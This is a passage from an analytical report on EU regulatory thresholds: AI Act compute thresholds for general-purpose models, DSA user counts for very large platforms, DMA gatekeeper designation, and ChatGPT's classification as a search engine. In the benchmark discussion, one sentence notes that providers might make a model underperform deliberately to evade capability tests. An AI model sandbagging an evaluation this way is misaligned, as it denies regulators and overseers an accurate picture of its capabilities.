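The Commission will have more need of its power to designate models if many capable ones fall below 10^25 FLOP. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), another external study for the JRC, reviews the evidence on how closely compute is related to capability. The relationship is strongest for pre-training. In data on 231 language models, those trained with more compute were better at predicting text. Compute also helps to predict average scores across many tasks, but it does not reliably predict performance on any one task. This is a problem for a law about systemic risk, since the danger may lie in one skill, such as finding security flaws.

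Reinforcement learning has weakened the relationship. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, used about 20% of its training compute after pre-training. They admit they would probably not have expected this a year earlier. At that share, a developer that used 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pre-training would use another 2 × 10^24 afterwards, bringing the total exactly to the threshold.

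The EU's count includes most of that extra compute. But later training can greatly improve particular skills with fairly little compute, so two models with the same total may differ widely in what they can do. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that regulators would have to stretch the words "used for its training" to capture what makes reasoning models capable. The guidelines, published later that year, partly did this by including the compute used to generate private synthetic data.

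Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, a paper from September, compared the EU threshold with a revoked American one and the United Kingdom's emerging code, and found that none of them attaches any duty to the compute a model uses to answer its users. Ansari identifies three ways in which capability now increases after training:

- The model spends longer on each request.
- Developers place it in a loop with tools and memory, so that a modest model becomes a capable agent.
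- Developers compress it to run on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can monitor it.

Ansari concludes that the claim that training compute determines capability is "empirically false at the frontier". This conclusion relies on earlier research, while the paper's own contribution is a set of ratings for ways to govern AI in use. The earlier research supports a weaker claim, that training compute is one of several things that determine capability. Ansari still recommends compute thresholds as a first screen.

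Efficiency gains weaken the proxy further because better methods, including distillation, let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. Erben and colleagues could not say precisely how fast efficiency improves at the frontier because the necessary experiments are too expensive. The price of computation also falls by a factor of about 1.35 a year. Using a 2024 estimate, they put the cost of 10^25 FLOP at roughly $7 million, which would fall to about $3.8 million after two years.

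Compute nevertheless has an advantage over benchmark scores, because a developer can estimate it before training starts. It remains a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, although training compute of 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the threshold, is a poor reason to assume that a model is safe.

### Ways to move the threshold

Article 51(3) requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technology makes this necessary. It can do this without a new law, by delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. According to its Q&A, the Commission could change the number or add other thresholds. It can also update the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act, which might let it set a figure for the number of end users.

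Whether the threshold should rise or fall is disputed. To cover every model with a given level of capability, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. Covering only the leading models would mean raising it, because the compute used for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. The Act defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models, which better fits the aim of covering only the leading ones.

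Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it twice a year. They want the threshold to cover only the top 10 to 20 models, so that the regulator can examine each one properly. A 405-billion-parameter model trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP would then fall below it. They also consider a moving threshold set at a tenth of the largest known training run. If that run used 6 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 6 × 10^25. Developers would find this hard to plan around, and a leading company could shift the threshold by choosing when to disclose a large run.

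Erben and colleagues would rely on designation under Article 51(1)(b) to cover smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. This makes a higher threshold easier to defend, but it reverses the burden of proof, because the Commission has to find a model below the threshold and make the case for designating it. Raising the threshold makes sense only if the AI Office uses its power to designate.

Benchmarks could make it easier to designate a model below the threshold. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) suggests testing models on a set of benchmarks covering knowledge, science, mathematics and programming. Principal component analysis would combine the results into one weighted score, and a model would have high-impact capabilities if its score matched that of a chosen reference model. The paper's worked example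 uses four benchmarks and more than 30 models. Unlike a FLOP count, the score reflects good training data and efficient methods.

The result depends on the choice of reference model. Hobbhahn and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as an illustration, but it dates from 2024 and is now far behind the frontier. Keeping it as the reference would cover many ordinary models. They recommend updating the benchmarks and the reference every six months. Providers might also make a model underperform deliberately, and nobody can run the tests until the model exists. A basket of benchmarks like this would miss ESM3, because a protein model cannot answer the questions.

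CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, criticises the compute thresholds as a significant shift away from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product works. A combined test of compute, benchmarks and reach would reduce that problem, but it would lose the certainty that makes a single number attractive to providers.

The three JRC studies are among six that the Joint Research Centre (2025) announced in October 2025 to help the Commission apply the Act. They give the views of outside experts and do not bind the Commission.

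Governments have also pressed for a change. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies, and that the Commission would brief member states on its plans that September. The Commission still had not committed to an update by April 2026, according to *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in the July 2026 text of the Act, and the Commission does not appear to have adopted a delegated act to change it since.

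## Counting users under the Digital Services Act

Under the DSA, as under the AI Act, the company does the first calculation. Article 24(2) requires online platforms and search engines to publish, at least once every six months, their average number of monthly users in the EU. The first figures were due on 17 February 2023.

### From a published figure to a designation

The Commission checks that the service is an online platform or a search engine and that it averaged at least 45 million users over six months. If a platform had 41, 43, 44, 46, 48 and 51 million users in six successive months, its average would be 45.5 million, so it would qualify even though it was below the threshold for half the period.

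The designation of Amazon's online shop took just over two months, according to the EU General Court's *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). Amazon published a figure above 45 million users on 17 February 2023. Five days later the Commission sent the company its preliminary findings and informed Luxembourg, Amazon's home country in the EU, which had no objections. Amazon replied on 15 March and did not dispute that its shop met the threshold. The Commission designated the shop and 18 other services under Article 33 on 25 April, and they had four months to comply.

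A service can qualify soon after it launches. The shopping site Temu opened in the EU in April 2023, and the Commission designated it in May 2024. Shein began letting other traders sell on its site in June 2023, reported 108 million users in February 2024 and was designated by the end of April. The European Commission's report on designation, *Application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), uses both cases as evidence that a test based only on reach is fast.

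The threshold applies to each service separately. Google has five services on the list, each above the threshold by itself. A company with two platforms of 30 million users each would have neither on the list, even if no one used both and the company therefore reached 60 million people.

The Commission must adjust the threshold if the EU's population rises or falls by at least 5% from its 2020 level. A 5% change is about 22 million people, and by October 2025 the population had grown by only 2.7 million.

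A service comes off the list if it stays below the threshold for an uninterrupted year. Only Stripchat, a pornographic site, has done so. The Commission designated it in December 2023 and ended the designation on 27 May 2025, and the stricter duties lapsed four months later. On the day it ended the designation, the Commission also opened formal proceedings against Stripchat, and it issued preliminary findings in March 2026.

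### Who counts as a user

The DSA's term for a user is "active recipient". According to *Explaining VLOP* (Rijo, 2026), an active recipient of a platform is anyone who asks the service to host information or who is exposed to information that it hosts and spreads through its interface. A trader who lists a lamp on a marketplace is an active recipient, and so is a shopper who only looks at the lamp. The law firm Allen & Overy notes that active recipients do not have to be registered users or buyers. For search engines, the Commission's guidance covers only people who submit a query and receive results, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2023), a law firm's publication.

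| Person or program | Does it count in a given month? |
|---|---|
| Someone who watches a video on a platform without an account | Yes |
| Someone with an account who never opens the service that month | No |
| Someone who uses the same service on a phone and a laptop | Once |
| Someone who views a third-party seller's product and buys nothing | Yes |
| Someone who opens a search engine's home page but searches for nothing | No |
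| A bot | The company may leave it out if it can identify it |

Counting people without accounts is difficult because a company may not recognise a returning visitor. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million logged-out site visits. Many of those visits probably come from repeat visitors or people who also have accounts, so adding the two figures would count some people more than once. The true number is above 45.2 million, but LinkedIn's published figures do not show by how much.

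### A count without a binding method

Article 33(3) allows the Commission to set a binding method for counting users through a delegated act, the same kind of instrument that could change the AI Act's compute threshold. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have done so for designations. Companies still rely on a question-and-answer document from the European Commission (2023), which gives the views of Commission officials and does not bind the Commission.

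The counting method matters most for a service close to the threshold. Roblox, a platform where people create and play games, declared 46.6 million monthly users and joined the list in August 2026. It qualifies as an online platform because its users publish their games to the public. It exceeds the threshold by 1.6 million users, one of the smallest margins on the list (PPC Land, 2026).

Suppose that 4% of those 46.6 million users were bots that Roblox had counted but could identify. Leaving them out would reduce the figure to about 44.7 million, just below the threshold. The guidance permits companies to discount bots but does not require it, so Roblox's choice would determine whether it qualified. Nothing suggests that Roblox's figure is wrong. Now that Roblox is on the list, its audience would have to stay below 45 million for a year before it could be removed.

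The choice of counting method hardly matters for the largest services. Google declares 364 million users for Google Search, which would still meet the threshold if the true number were one-eighth of that.

The Commission does not have to accept a company's figure. It can ask how the company calculated it, and Article 33(4) also lets it use "any other information available". It designated Pornhub, Stripchat and XVideos in December 2023 after investigations, according to Digital Watch's *EU Commission designates Pornhub, Stripchat, and XVideos as VLOPs*. The Commission's current list gives Pornhub "above 45" million users, with the Commission's own finding as the source. Most other figures on the list come from the companies, and the Commission publishes them without endorsing the companies' methods.

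### Zalando and the mixed audience

Zalando, a German online fashion shop, sells its own stock and, through its Partner Programme, products from other companies. Only the Partner Programme makes it an online platform, because it involves hosting information from others. The Commission counted all 83 million of the site's monthly users. Zalando argued that only about 30 million should count, an estimate based on the value of sales under the Partner Programme.

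The General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled for the Commission on 3 September 2025. The press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal against the designation* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025) sets out the reasoning. When Zalando and a partner sold the same product, the site had one page for it, with the same text and pictures, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after a step such as choosing a size. Because Zalando could not tell which of its users had seen partners' information, the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it.

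Neither number is a good measurement. An estimate based on sales misses people who viewed partners' products without buying anything, although the law counts them. The figure of 83 million almost certainly includes people who saw only Zalando's own stock. The court resolved this uncertainty against Zalando because the company could not tell which users had seen partners' products. This is reasonable in that only Zalando can redesign its site or its records, but it means that a company's record-keeping can affect its legal status.

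A Zalando spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the lack of a common method leads to "incoherent, uneven application of the law". Zalando appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Brandstätter (2025) expected Zalando to challenge the definition used to count users and to dispute who bears the burden of proof (*Zalando to argue EU court used ‘flawed definition’ in DSA ruling*).

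The Commission's list now shows 74.5 million users for Zalando's own retail business and 26.8 million for third-party content. If the Court of Justice required the Commission to count only people who had seen partners' listings, and accepted the company's way of counting them, Zalando would be far below the threshold.

### WhatsApp's channels and private chats

Private messaging does not make a service an online platform, because messages go to people the sender has chosen and not to the public. But WhatsApp, a messaging app, also has Channels, a feature for broadcasting updates to anyone who wants to follow them. Creatives Unite's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform under DSA* reports that Channels averaged 51.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025. The Commission designated WhatsApp on that basis on 26 January 2026, excluding its private messaging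 service.

The figure of 51.7 million includes people who read WhatsApp channels, such as a football club's, but not people who use the app only for private messages. If Channels had reached only 40 million people, the Commission could not have designated WhatsApp, however many people used the app for private messages.

WhatsApp and Zalando both combine an activity that the platform rules cover with one that they do not, but only WhatsApp had a separate user figure for the covered part. Dividing a service like this makes the count more accurate, but it leaves a gap if a harmful message spreads mainly through private groups.

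### Amazon's challenge to the threshold

Amazon accepted that its shop had more than 45 million users but argued that the threshold itself was unlawful for marketplaces. It said that the stricter duties were costly and that marketplaces did not create the systemic risks the duties were meant to reduce. Banks form a system because the failure of one can spread to others, whereas online shops do not depend on one another. Amazon also argued that customers' reviews and advertisements mostly concern products, so they pose little risk to elections or public health.

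The EU General Court rejected Amazon's challenge on 19 November 2025. It held that a systemic risk under the DSA is a risk to society that could affect a significant part of the EU's population, and that marketplaces can create one without forming a system. Amazon's advertising rules ban political advertisements and misleading content, among other things, and the court took this as a sign that people could use a marketplace to spread such material.

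Amazon also disputed that large marketplaces are more dangerous. It argued that illegal products are more likely to appear on small sites, because large ones have a reputation to protect. The court replied that more people can obtain a dangerous product when a marketplace has a larger audience.

A service can be safer for each user and still expose more people to harm. Suppose that one in 100,000 visitors to a shop with 180 million monthly users comes across a dangerous product, compared with one in 10,000 at a shop with 5 million. The larger shop is ten times safer for each visitor, but 1,800 people there see such a product, against 500 at the smaller one. Four of these smaller shops would together expose 2,000 people, yet each would be far below the threshold. A user count therefore identifies the services where one company can prevent the most harm, but it can miss harm that is large in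 total and spread across many small services.

Amazon also argued that lawmakers could have used qualitative criteria, or a presumption based on user numbers that companies could rebut, as in the DMA. The Commission had considered qualitative criteria before proposing the DSA and decided that judging each case separately would be slower, more expensive and less predictable. Amazon did not dispute that the process would take longer and cost more, and the court accepted this as a sufficient answer. The court also rejected an equality argument, finding that distinguishing platforms by their number of users was not arbitrary, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Amazon’s action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025).

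The ruling offers limited support for the threshold. EU courts give lawmakers broad discretion on complex economic and social questions, so Amazon had to show that the rule was "manifestly inappropriate". The court found the test of 45 million users lawful but did not decide whether it was the best one. Amazon has appealed, according to MLex's *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*.

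### Meta, TikTok and the supervisory fee

Providers of designated services pay an annual fee that funds their supervision. The fee rises with the number of users, up to a limit of 0.05% of the provider's worldwide annual net income, so a company with a net income of €10 billion would pay at most €5 million. Fees charged in 2025 totalled about €54.8 million.

The Commission needed comparable user figures to divide the costs for 2023. The companies had used different methods and data for their own figures, and some claimed confidentiality, so the Commission estimated every service's audience with a common method based on data from two outside firms, SensorTower and Similarweb. It annexed the method to each fee decision.

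TikTok argued that the Commission should have used the figures the companies had reported and asked for more information if those were inadequate. It also said the Commission had no power to create a counting method in an individual fee decision. Meta also alleged errors in the method, according to MLex's *TikTok and Meta challenge Commission supervisory fees in EU court* (2025).

On 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled the fee decisions for TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data, but found that it had made a procedural mistake. A method so central to the fee had to be in a delegated act, not in an annex to individual decisions. The court kept the decisions in effect until the Commission corrects the mistake, for up to 12 months after the judgments become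 final, so the companies did not get their money back immediately.

Both judgments were under appeal by March 2026, according to the European Commission's *Overall annual costs incurred for the fulfilment of the Commission’s tasks* (2026). That report lists eleven pending fee cases, including new ones brought by Amazon and Zalando.

These cases concern fees, but they could change how the Commission designates services, because the court held that "active recipient" has the same meaning throughout the DSA. If the Commission adopts a detailed method for fees, it will find it hard to justify a different one for designation. A common method would address Zalando's complaint about uneven treatment, but it could move a service like Roblox across the threshold even if its audience stayed the same.

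### What a user count measures

Counting users is a direct way to measure exposure. If a platform recommends a false claim about a vaccine or a marketplace lists a dangerous toy, the number of users limits how many people can come across it there.

The European Commission concluded in November 2025 that the threshold was "well calibrated". It pointed to the number and variety of services designated, both of which exceeded its original estimates. This is good evidence that the threshold covers many kinds of large service, but it is little help in judging whether services just below 45 million users are less dangerous. The Commission has to evaluate the DSA again by November 2027.

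The user count doesn't measure how much time people spend on a service. If 46 million people visit a recipe site for five minutes a month and 20 million use a video app for an hour a day, they spend about 3.8 million hours a month on the site and 600 million on the app. Assuming both services are online platforms, only the recipe site qualifies as a very large online platform, although the app has far more opportunity to affect its users' sleep or mood.

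The user count also leaves out why people use a service and who they are. Google Maps has 275.6 million users and Wikipedia has 151.1 million, but finding a pharmacy and reading about a war expose people to different risks. Roblox's total of 46.6 million users does not show how many are children. The law addresses these differences only after designation, when each company assesses its own service.

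An EU-wide total also does not show where the users are. Poland has about 37 million people, so a social network used by everyone in Poland and nobody elsewhere would fall about 8 million short of the threshold, even if it dominated the country's political debate.

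## Designating a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act

The DMA uses the same figure of 45 million users as the DSA, but audience size is only part of its test, because a recipe site can have millions of visitors without any business depending on it.

### Three conditions and the numbers for each

Article 3(1) of the DMA sets three conditions for designating a gatekeeper. All three require judgement, so Article 3(2) links each one to numerical thresholds.

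| Condition | Numbers that create the presumption |
|---|---|
| The company has a significant impact on the EU's internal market | Either €7.5 billion or more in EU turnover three financial years running, or a market value that averaged €75 billion or more in the latest year; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
| It provides a core platform service that is an important gateway for business users to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
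| Its position is entrenched and durable, or foreseeably will be in the near future | Both user numbers met in each of the last three financial years |

The market-value test can cover a company that investors value highly even if it earns little in Europe. For unlisted companies, the test uses an estimate of fair market value.

End users count if they are established or located in the EU, but business users count only if they are established there. If 30,000 Chinese traders and 8,000 EU traders sell to Europeans through a marketplace, it has only 8,000 business users under the DMA and falls short of the threshold. An annex to the DMA sets out how to count both groups, whereas the DSA still has no binding method.

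Suppose that a marketplace operates in five member states and that it and its owner have these figures:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's EU turnover | €5 billion | €6 billion | €7.8 billion |
| Owner's average market value | €60 billion | €72 billion | €80 billion |
| Monthly end users in the EU | 47 million | 52 million | 58 million |
| Yearly business users in the EU | 9,000 | 12,000 | 15,000 |

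At the end of 2026, the owner meets the financial threshold for the first condition through its market value, although its turnover passed €7.5 billion in only one year. The marketplace meets the user thresholds for a gateway, but it had only 9,000 business users in 2024, so it does not yet qualify for the presumption that its position is entrenched.

If the figures hold up, the owner will meet every threshold at the end of 2027. It would have to notify the Commission by the end of February 2028. The Commission would then decide by about early May, and the duties would begin in November 2028.

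### Notification and decision

A company must notify the Commission within two months of meeting the thresholds. The Commission then has 45 working days from receiving complete information to designate it. If the company fails to notify and also fails to supply the figures the Commission formally requests, the Commission can designate it using the information it has.

Apple submitted a complete notification on 3 July 2023, according to the European Commission's designation decision. On 25 July the Commission sent Apple its preliminary views, including a list of the services it intended to cover. It designated Apple as a gatekeeper on 5 September, just over nine weeks after the notification.

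Once a company is a gatekeeper, only the user thresholds matter for its other services. It must notify the Commission of each further core platform service that has met them for three years. In April 2026 the Commission's list had 23 services.

A company may not split up a service to stay below the thresholds. If the owner of a marketplace with 60 million users divided it into two sites of 30 million for that purpose, the Commission could still designate the owner as a gatekeeper. Deciding where one service ends and another begins can be harder. Apple has gone to court over the Commission's treatment of the App Store as a single service, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026).

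### Rebutting the presumption

A company makes its rebuttal in its notification, and the arguments must concern the circumstances in which the service operates. The Commission can reject weak arguments within the 45 working days. If the arguments manifestly call the presumption into question, it can open a market investigation, which it tries to finish within five months.

Rebuttals are meant to be exceptional, but they have often succeeded. By April 2026 the Commission had received 15, according to the *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026) that accompanied its review of the DMA. It accepted seven outright, rejected three and investigated five. Companies choose which services to contest, and they did not contest most of the 23 on the list, so these results do not show that the standard is lenient.

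The Commission accepted the rebuttals for Google's Gmail and Microsoft's Outlook.com because email uses open standards. A shop can email a Gmail user from any provider, so Google does not control access to that customer the way an app store operator does.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, contested its designation as a gatekeeper, arguing that its market value came mostly from its business in China and that TikTok was a challenger to established social networks. The EU's General Court dismissed the case on 17 July 2024. It held that ByteDance's high global value and large European audience together showed that the company had the means to make money from that audience, even if its EU turnover was still low. The court also found that TikTok was no longer merely a challenger, because it had kept growing after rivals launched competing products.

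The court also approved how the Commission had applied the burden of proof. ByteDance appealed, and the case was still pending in May 2026.

Apple had more success with two smaller services, Apple Maps and its advertising service, Apple Ads. On 27 November 2025 it notified the Commission that both had met the thresholds but argued that they were small players in their markets, as RTÉ's *EU to decide if Apple's Ads and Maps qualify as gatekeepers* reported. Ten weeks later the Commission agreed and designated neither service. Its announcement, *Commission finds that Apple Ads and Apple Maps should not be designated* (2026), cited the "relatively low overall usage rate" of Apple Maps in the EU and the very limited scale of Apple Ads in online advertising.

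Usage of Apple Maps is low compared with Google Maps, even though Apple had notified it as meeting the threshold of 45 million monthly users. Google declares 275.6 million users for Google Maps under the DSA, about six times that threshold. A restaurant missing from Apple Maps can still reach most people who look for restaurants on a map. The user threshold doesn't measure whether businesses have a better way to reach the same customers.

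Competitors can also challenge a decision to leave a service off the list. Opera, a Norwegian browser company, has sued the Commission for not designating Microsoft as a gatekeeper for its Edge browser. The General Court had not ruled by May 2026.

### How Facebook Marketplace left the list

The Commission can amend or repeal a designation if the facts behind it change substantially. It must also review each gatekeeper's status at least every three years, and it planned to review Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft during 2026. A gatekeeper's duties continue to apply during a review.

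Facebook Marketplace, where people buy and sell mostly second-hand goods, was the first service to be removed from the list. The Commission had included it in Meta's designation in September 2023. On 5 March 2024 Meta asked for its removal, saying it had taken steps to limit Marketplace to sales between consumers. These included removing the users the Commission had counted as businesses.

The Commission found that Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 business users in 2024 and ended its designation on 23 April 2025, more than 13 months after Meta's request. Because the number of business users was sufficient grounds, the Commission did not examine Meta's other argument, that Marketplace was too small to be an important gateway.

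Unlike Apple, Meta won by changing the service itself. This outcome fits a law about businesses' dependence on platforms, because Meta cannot exploit business sellers on a site that has none. But losing access to Marketplace may have been worse for any small trader that had relied on it than dealing with a gatekeeper.

### Designation below the thresholds

Under Article 3(8), the Commission can designate a company that does not meet all the numbers. The company still has to meet the three conditions, but here the Commission has to show that it does. It considers whichever of these factors are relevant:

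- the company's size and position
- the number of business users and end users
- network effects, which make a service more valuable as more people use it, and advantages from data
- benefits of scale, including from activities outside the EU
- lock-in, such as the cost of switching to another provider
- a corporate structure that lets the company use one business to strengthen another
- other features of the business or service

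The DMA does not weight these factors. The Commission also considers foreseeable developments, such as a planned merger. It aims to send the company preliminary findings within six months and finish within twelve, but neither deadline is binding. If a company seriously obstructs the investigation and persists after a warning, the Commission can designate it on the facts available.

The Commission first used this power in April 2024 for iPadOS, Apple's tablet operating system. iPadOS had far more than 10,000 business users, mostly app developers, but fewer than 45 million end users.

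### Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure

The DMA has listed cloud computing as a core platform service from the start. But in 2023 no major cloud provider notified its service, and the providers told the Commission they did not meet the thresholds.

The DMA's numerical thresholds suit a marketplace or an app store better than a cloud provider, which rents out computing power and storage. If a bank runs an app with five million users on Amazon Web Services (AWS), the bank has the contract with Amazon, and the app's users may not know that AWS is involved. It is doubtful whether they count as end users of AWS under the DMA. *AWS and Azure Face Scrutiny as EU Extends DMA Oversight* (Kirkwood, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that cloud providers had avoided designation because enterprise contracts make individual users difficult to count.

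The cloud market is nevertheless concentrated. Kirkwood puts the global shares of AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud at about 28%, 21% and 14%. European providers had only 15% of the European market in 2024.

On 18 November 2025 the Commission opened investigations into AWS and Azure, with help from the Dutch competition authority. On 25 June 2026 it reached a preliminary view and proposed designating both (European Commission, *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services*, 2026). It found that Amazon's and Microsoft's capacity and investment seemed to have significantly outpaced their competitors', and that customers appeared to face high switching costs. It treated the companies' existing gatekeeper status for other services as evidence of their impact on the internal market.

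The Commission designated both companies for their cloud services on 8 December 2026, about three weeks after its twelve-month target. The reasons appear in the European Commission's *Commission designates Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services under the Digital Markets Act*:

- Amazon and Microsoft are the largest cloud providers in the EU.
- Businesses in industries such as travel, healthcare, finance and retail need AWS and Azure to run digital services for consumers.
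- Both companies have held a durable leading position for nearly two decades.
- The size and breadth of the two services make customers strongly dependent on them, and proprietary technical features make it difficult to switch.
- Large investments in AI services, which businesses increasingly need, reinforce these advantages.

A cloud service can be a gateway even if nobody can count its end users, because its business customers can depend on it to reach their own customers. For example, a bank may serve its customers through an app that runs on AWS. If the app relies on software tools that only Amazon offers, the bank would have to rebuild part of the app before moving to another provider. Amazon could then raise prices or worsen its terms without losing the bank.

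The claim of nearly two decades fits AWS, which dates from 2006, better than Azure, which went on general sale in 2010. But both have existed for far longer than the three years the thresholds require.

AI had a larger role in the preliminary findings. In June the Commission described the companies' AI tools and partnerships as "a decisive factor in cloud procurement". A business that picks a provider for its AI models is likely to buy storage and computing from it too. The Commission also said that AWS and Azure appeared to keep a large proportion of the extra demand from AI, although rapid growth could have helped smaller cloud providers because many new customers had not yet chosen a provider. In the December reasons, AI investment reinforces advantages the companies already had, so the case for designation does not rest on AI alone.

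*EU Names AWS and Azure Cloud Gatekeepers* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would challenge its designation in court and that Microsoft criticised the Commission for leaving out Google Cloud. Microsoft's objection has some force. Google Cloud's global market share is seven percentage points below Azure's, which is seven points below AWS's, so market share alone does not explain why the Commission designated only two companies. Shares in the EU may differ, and the Commission also relied on how long the companies had led the market. But without a numerical threshold, the Commission has to justify which companies it includes.

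Both companies have until June 2027 to comply. Kirkwood expects the rules on switching between software services and moving data to apply directly, but notes that few of the other duties were written with cloud computing in mind. In a third investigation, also opened in November 2025, the Commission is examining whether the DMA's duties work for cloud services. Its report is due by May 2027 and may propose changes. Until then, designation may help cloud customers less than it helped app developers.

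### Companies that are not yet entrenched

The three-year requirement protects companies from designation after a brief success, but it also delays obligations for fast-growing services. Some respondents to the Commission's consultation therefore wanted a shorter period, particularly for AI platforms.

The DMA already offers a way to act earlier. The third condition also covers a company that will foreseeably have an entrenched position in the near future. The Commission can designate such a company after an investigation under Article 3(8), and it may then apply only some of the duties. It can choose one or more from a short list, which includes:

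- letting businesses offer different prices or terms elsewhere
- letting businesses promote offers to customers and make contracts with them outside the platform
- letting users install other companies' apps and app stores
- giving other companies access to the features of an operating system or virtual assistant
- letting users move their data, and giving businesses access to the data that their own activity generates
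- making it reasonably easy to stop using the service

The Commission may impose only the duties needed to stop the company from gaining an entrenched position by unfair means. Most of these duties make it easier for users and businesses to leave or use a rival. The list of available duties omits the ban on ranking the company's own products above others, the limits on combining personal data and the duty to share search data. Some of these omissions are surprising, since a growing company can entrench itself unfairly by favouring its own products.

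Suppose a service first exceeds both user thresholds in 2027. Under the ordinary route, its owner would meet the three-year test at the end of 2029 and have to comply by about November 2030. If the Commission opened an investigation in January 2028 and finished it in twelve months, the lighter duties could start in July 2029, about 16 months sooner.

The Commission had not used this power by April 2026. To use it, the Commission would have to predict that a company's lead will last in a market that is still changing. The company may already be entrenched by the time the evidence is strong, but acting sooner may burden a company that a rival would have overtaken anyway.

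### Whether the process is fair

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research centre, argued in its response to the DMA review that the designation process applies uneven standards. The Commission can rely on network effects and switching costs to designate a company below the thresholds, but a company above them must use similar evidence to call the presumption "manifestly" into question. The Commission can also rely on forecasts, but it is unclear whether a company's forecasts could ever outweigh past user numbers.

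Any presumption creates this difference. If the evidence about two services is evenly balanced, the Commission will designate the one with 46 million users and not the one with 44 million, because the company has the burden of proof in the first case and the Commission has it in the second. That is a drawback, but without a presumption the Commission would have to investigate every large service. The General Court accepted the arrangement in ByteDance's case, subject to the appeal. The rate at which the Commission has accepted rebuttals also suggests that companies can meet the standard.

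ICLE also contrasts iPadOS with iMessage, Apple's messaging service. The Commission designated iPadOS even though it was below a threshold, but did not designate iMessage because it had relatively few users compared with its rivals and was of limited importance to businesses. The two decisions are consistent if the test is whether businesses depend on the service, as app developers depend on iPadOS. But a company reading both decisions could not easily predict the next one, because the factors have no set weights. ICLE's complaint about legal certainty is therefore stronger than its complaint about unequal treatment.

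ICLE warns that unclear criteria could lead companies to avoid growth or new features. Meta did change a service to escape designation, by removing business users from Marketplace, but it was responding to a precise numerical threshold. Clearer criteria might therefore make such avoidance easier.

ICLE argues that companies have fewer procedural safeguards under the Act than in merger or antitrust cases, although fines can reach 20% of worldwide turnover. It criticises short deadlines, uncertain access to the Commission's economic analysis and limited opportunities to present arguments in person. In the cloud cases, Amazon and Microsoft could examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. This answers part of the objection but falls short of the oral hearing before an independent officer that companies have in antitrust cases.

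Some gatekeepers and their trade associations argue more broadly that the thresholds are arbitrary and may target companies from particular countries. Six of the seven gatekeepers are American groups and the other is Chinese, although Booking.com has its headquarters in Amsterdam. The thresholds apply to companies from anywhere, so this pattern may reflect who owns the largest platforms. It does not show whether lawmakers had those companies in mind when they chose the numbers.

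The European Commission rejected these criticisms in its *DMA Review*, concluding that the designation framework "remains fit for purpose". It said it would not amend the criteria but would explore targeted changes to its procedures. It argued that rebuttal addresses services that the quantitative thresholds wrongly include, while qualitative designation addresses those they wrongly leave out.

That answers the criticism that the thresholds are rigid, but it doesn't show how often they give the wrong result. The Commission was also judging its own law, a weakness AEI points to in the title of its paper, *The EU's Marking of Its Own Digital Markets Act Homework Found Wanting*. The Open Markets Institute, which supports strict enforcement, criticized the Commission for the opposite reason, calling the review a missed opportunity on cloud computing, AI and social media.

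The two remedies also work at very different speeds. Apple needed ten weeks to keep Ads and Maps off the list, while the Commission designated AWS and Azure more than three years after it named the first gatekeepers. The delay benefits large companies that the numerical thresholds don't cover and harms the businesses that depend on them.

Other respondents worried about platforms that dominate one region or a specialised market. A marketplace used by almost every trader in Poland but not used in any other country would not meet the three-country threshold. The Commission could still investigate it under Article 3(8), but would have to show that a business operating in only one country has a significant impact on the whole internal market.

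## Classifying a chatbot: how ChatGPT became a search engine in law

The Commission could see from OpenAI's own figures that ChatGPT reached enough people for the DSA's stricter duties. It took longer to decide whether ChatGPT was an online platform or a search engine. Lawmakers had defined both categories in 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

### Ten months above the threshold

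OpenAI counts only users of ChatGPT search, which retrieves live information from the web. The first two figures below come from The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*, and the newest comes from OpenAI's DSA page.

| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search | Multiple of the 45 million threshold |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million | 0.25 |
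| March 2025 | 41.3 million | 0.9 |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million | 2.7 |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million | 3.5 |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million | 4.1 |

ChatGPT's reported user count rose from 41.3 million to 120.4 million in a single reporting period in 2025, passing the threshold of 45 million. OpenAI published the higher figure on 22 October 2025. According to Euronews, a Commission spokesperson said the same day that ChatGPT "could potentially be in the scope of the DSA" and that an assessment had begun. The Commission designated ChatGPT ten months later, on 31 August 2026. The same steps had taken just over two months for Amazon's shop, which was clearly a platform.

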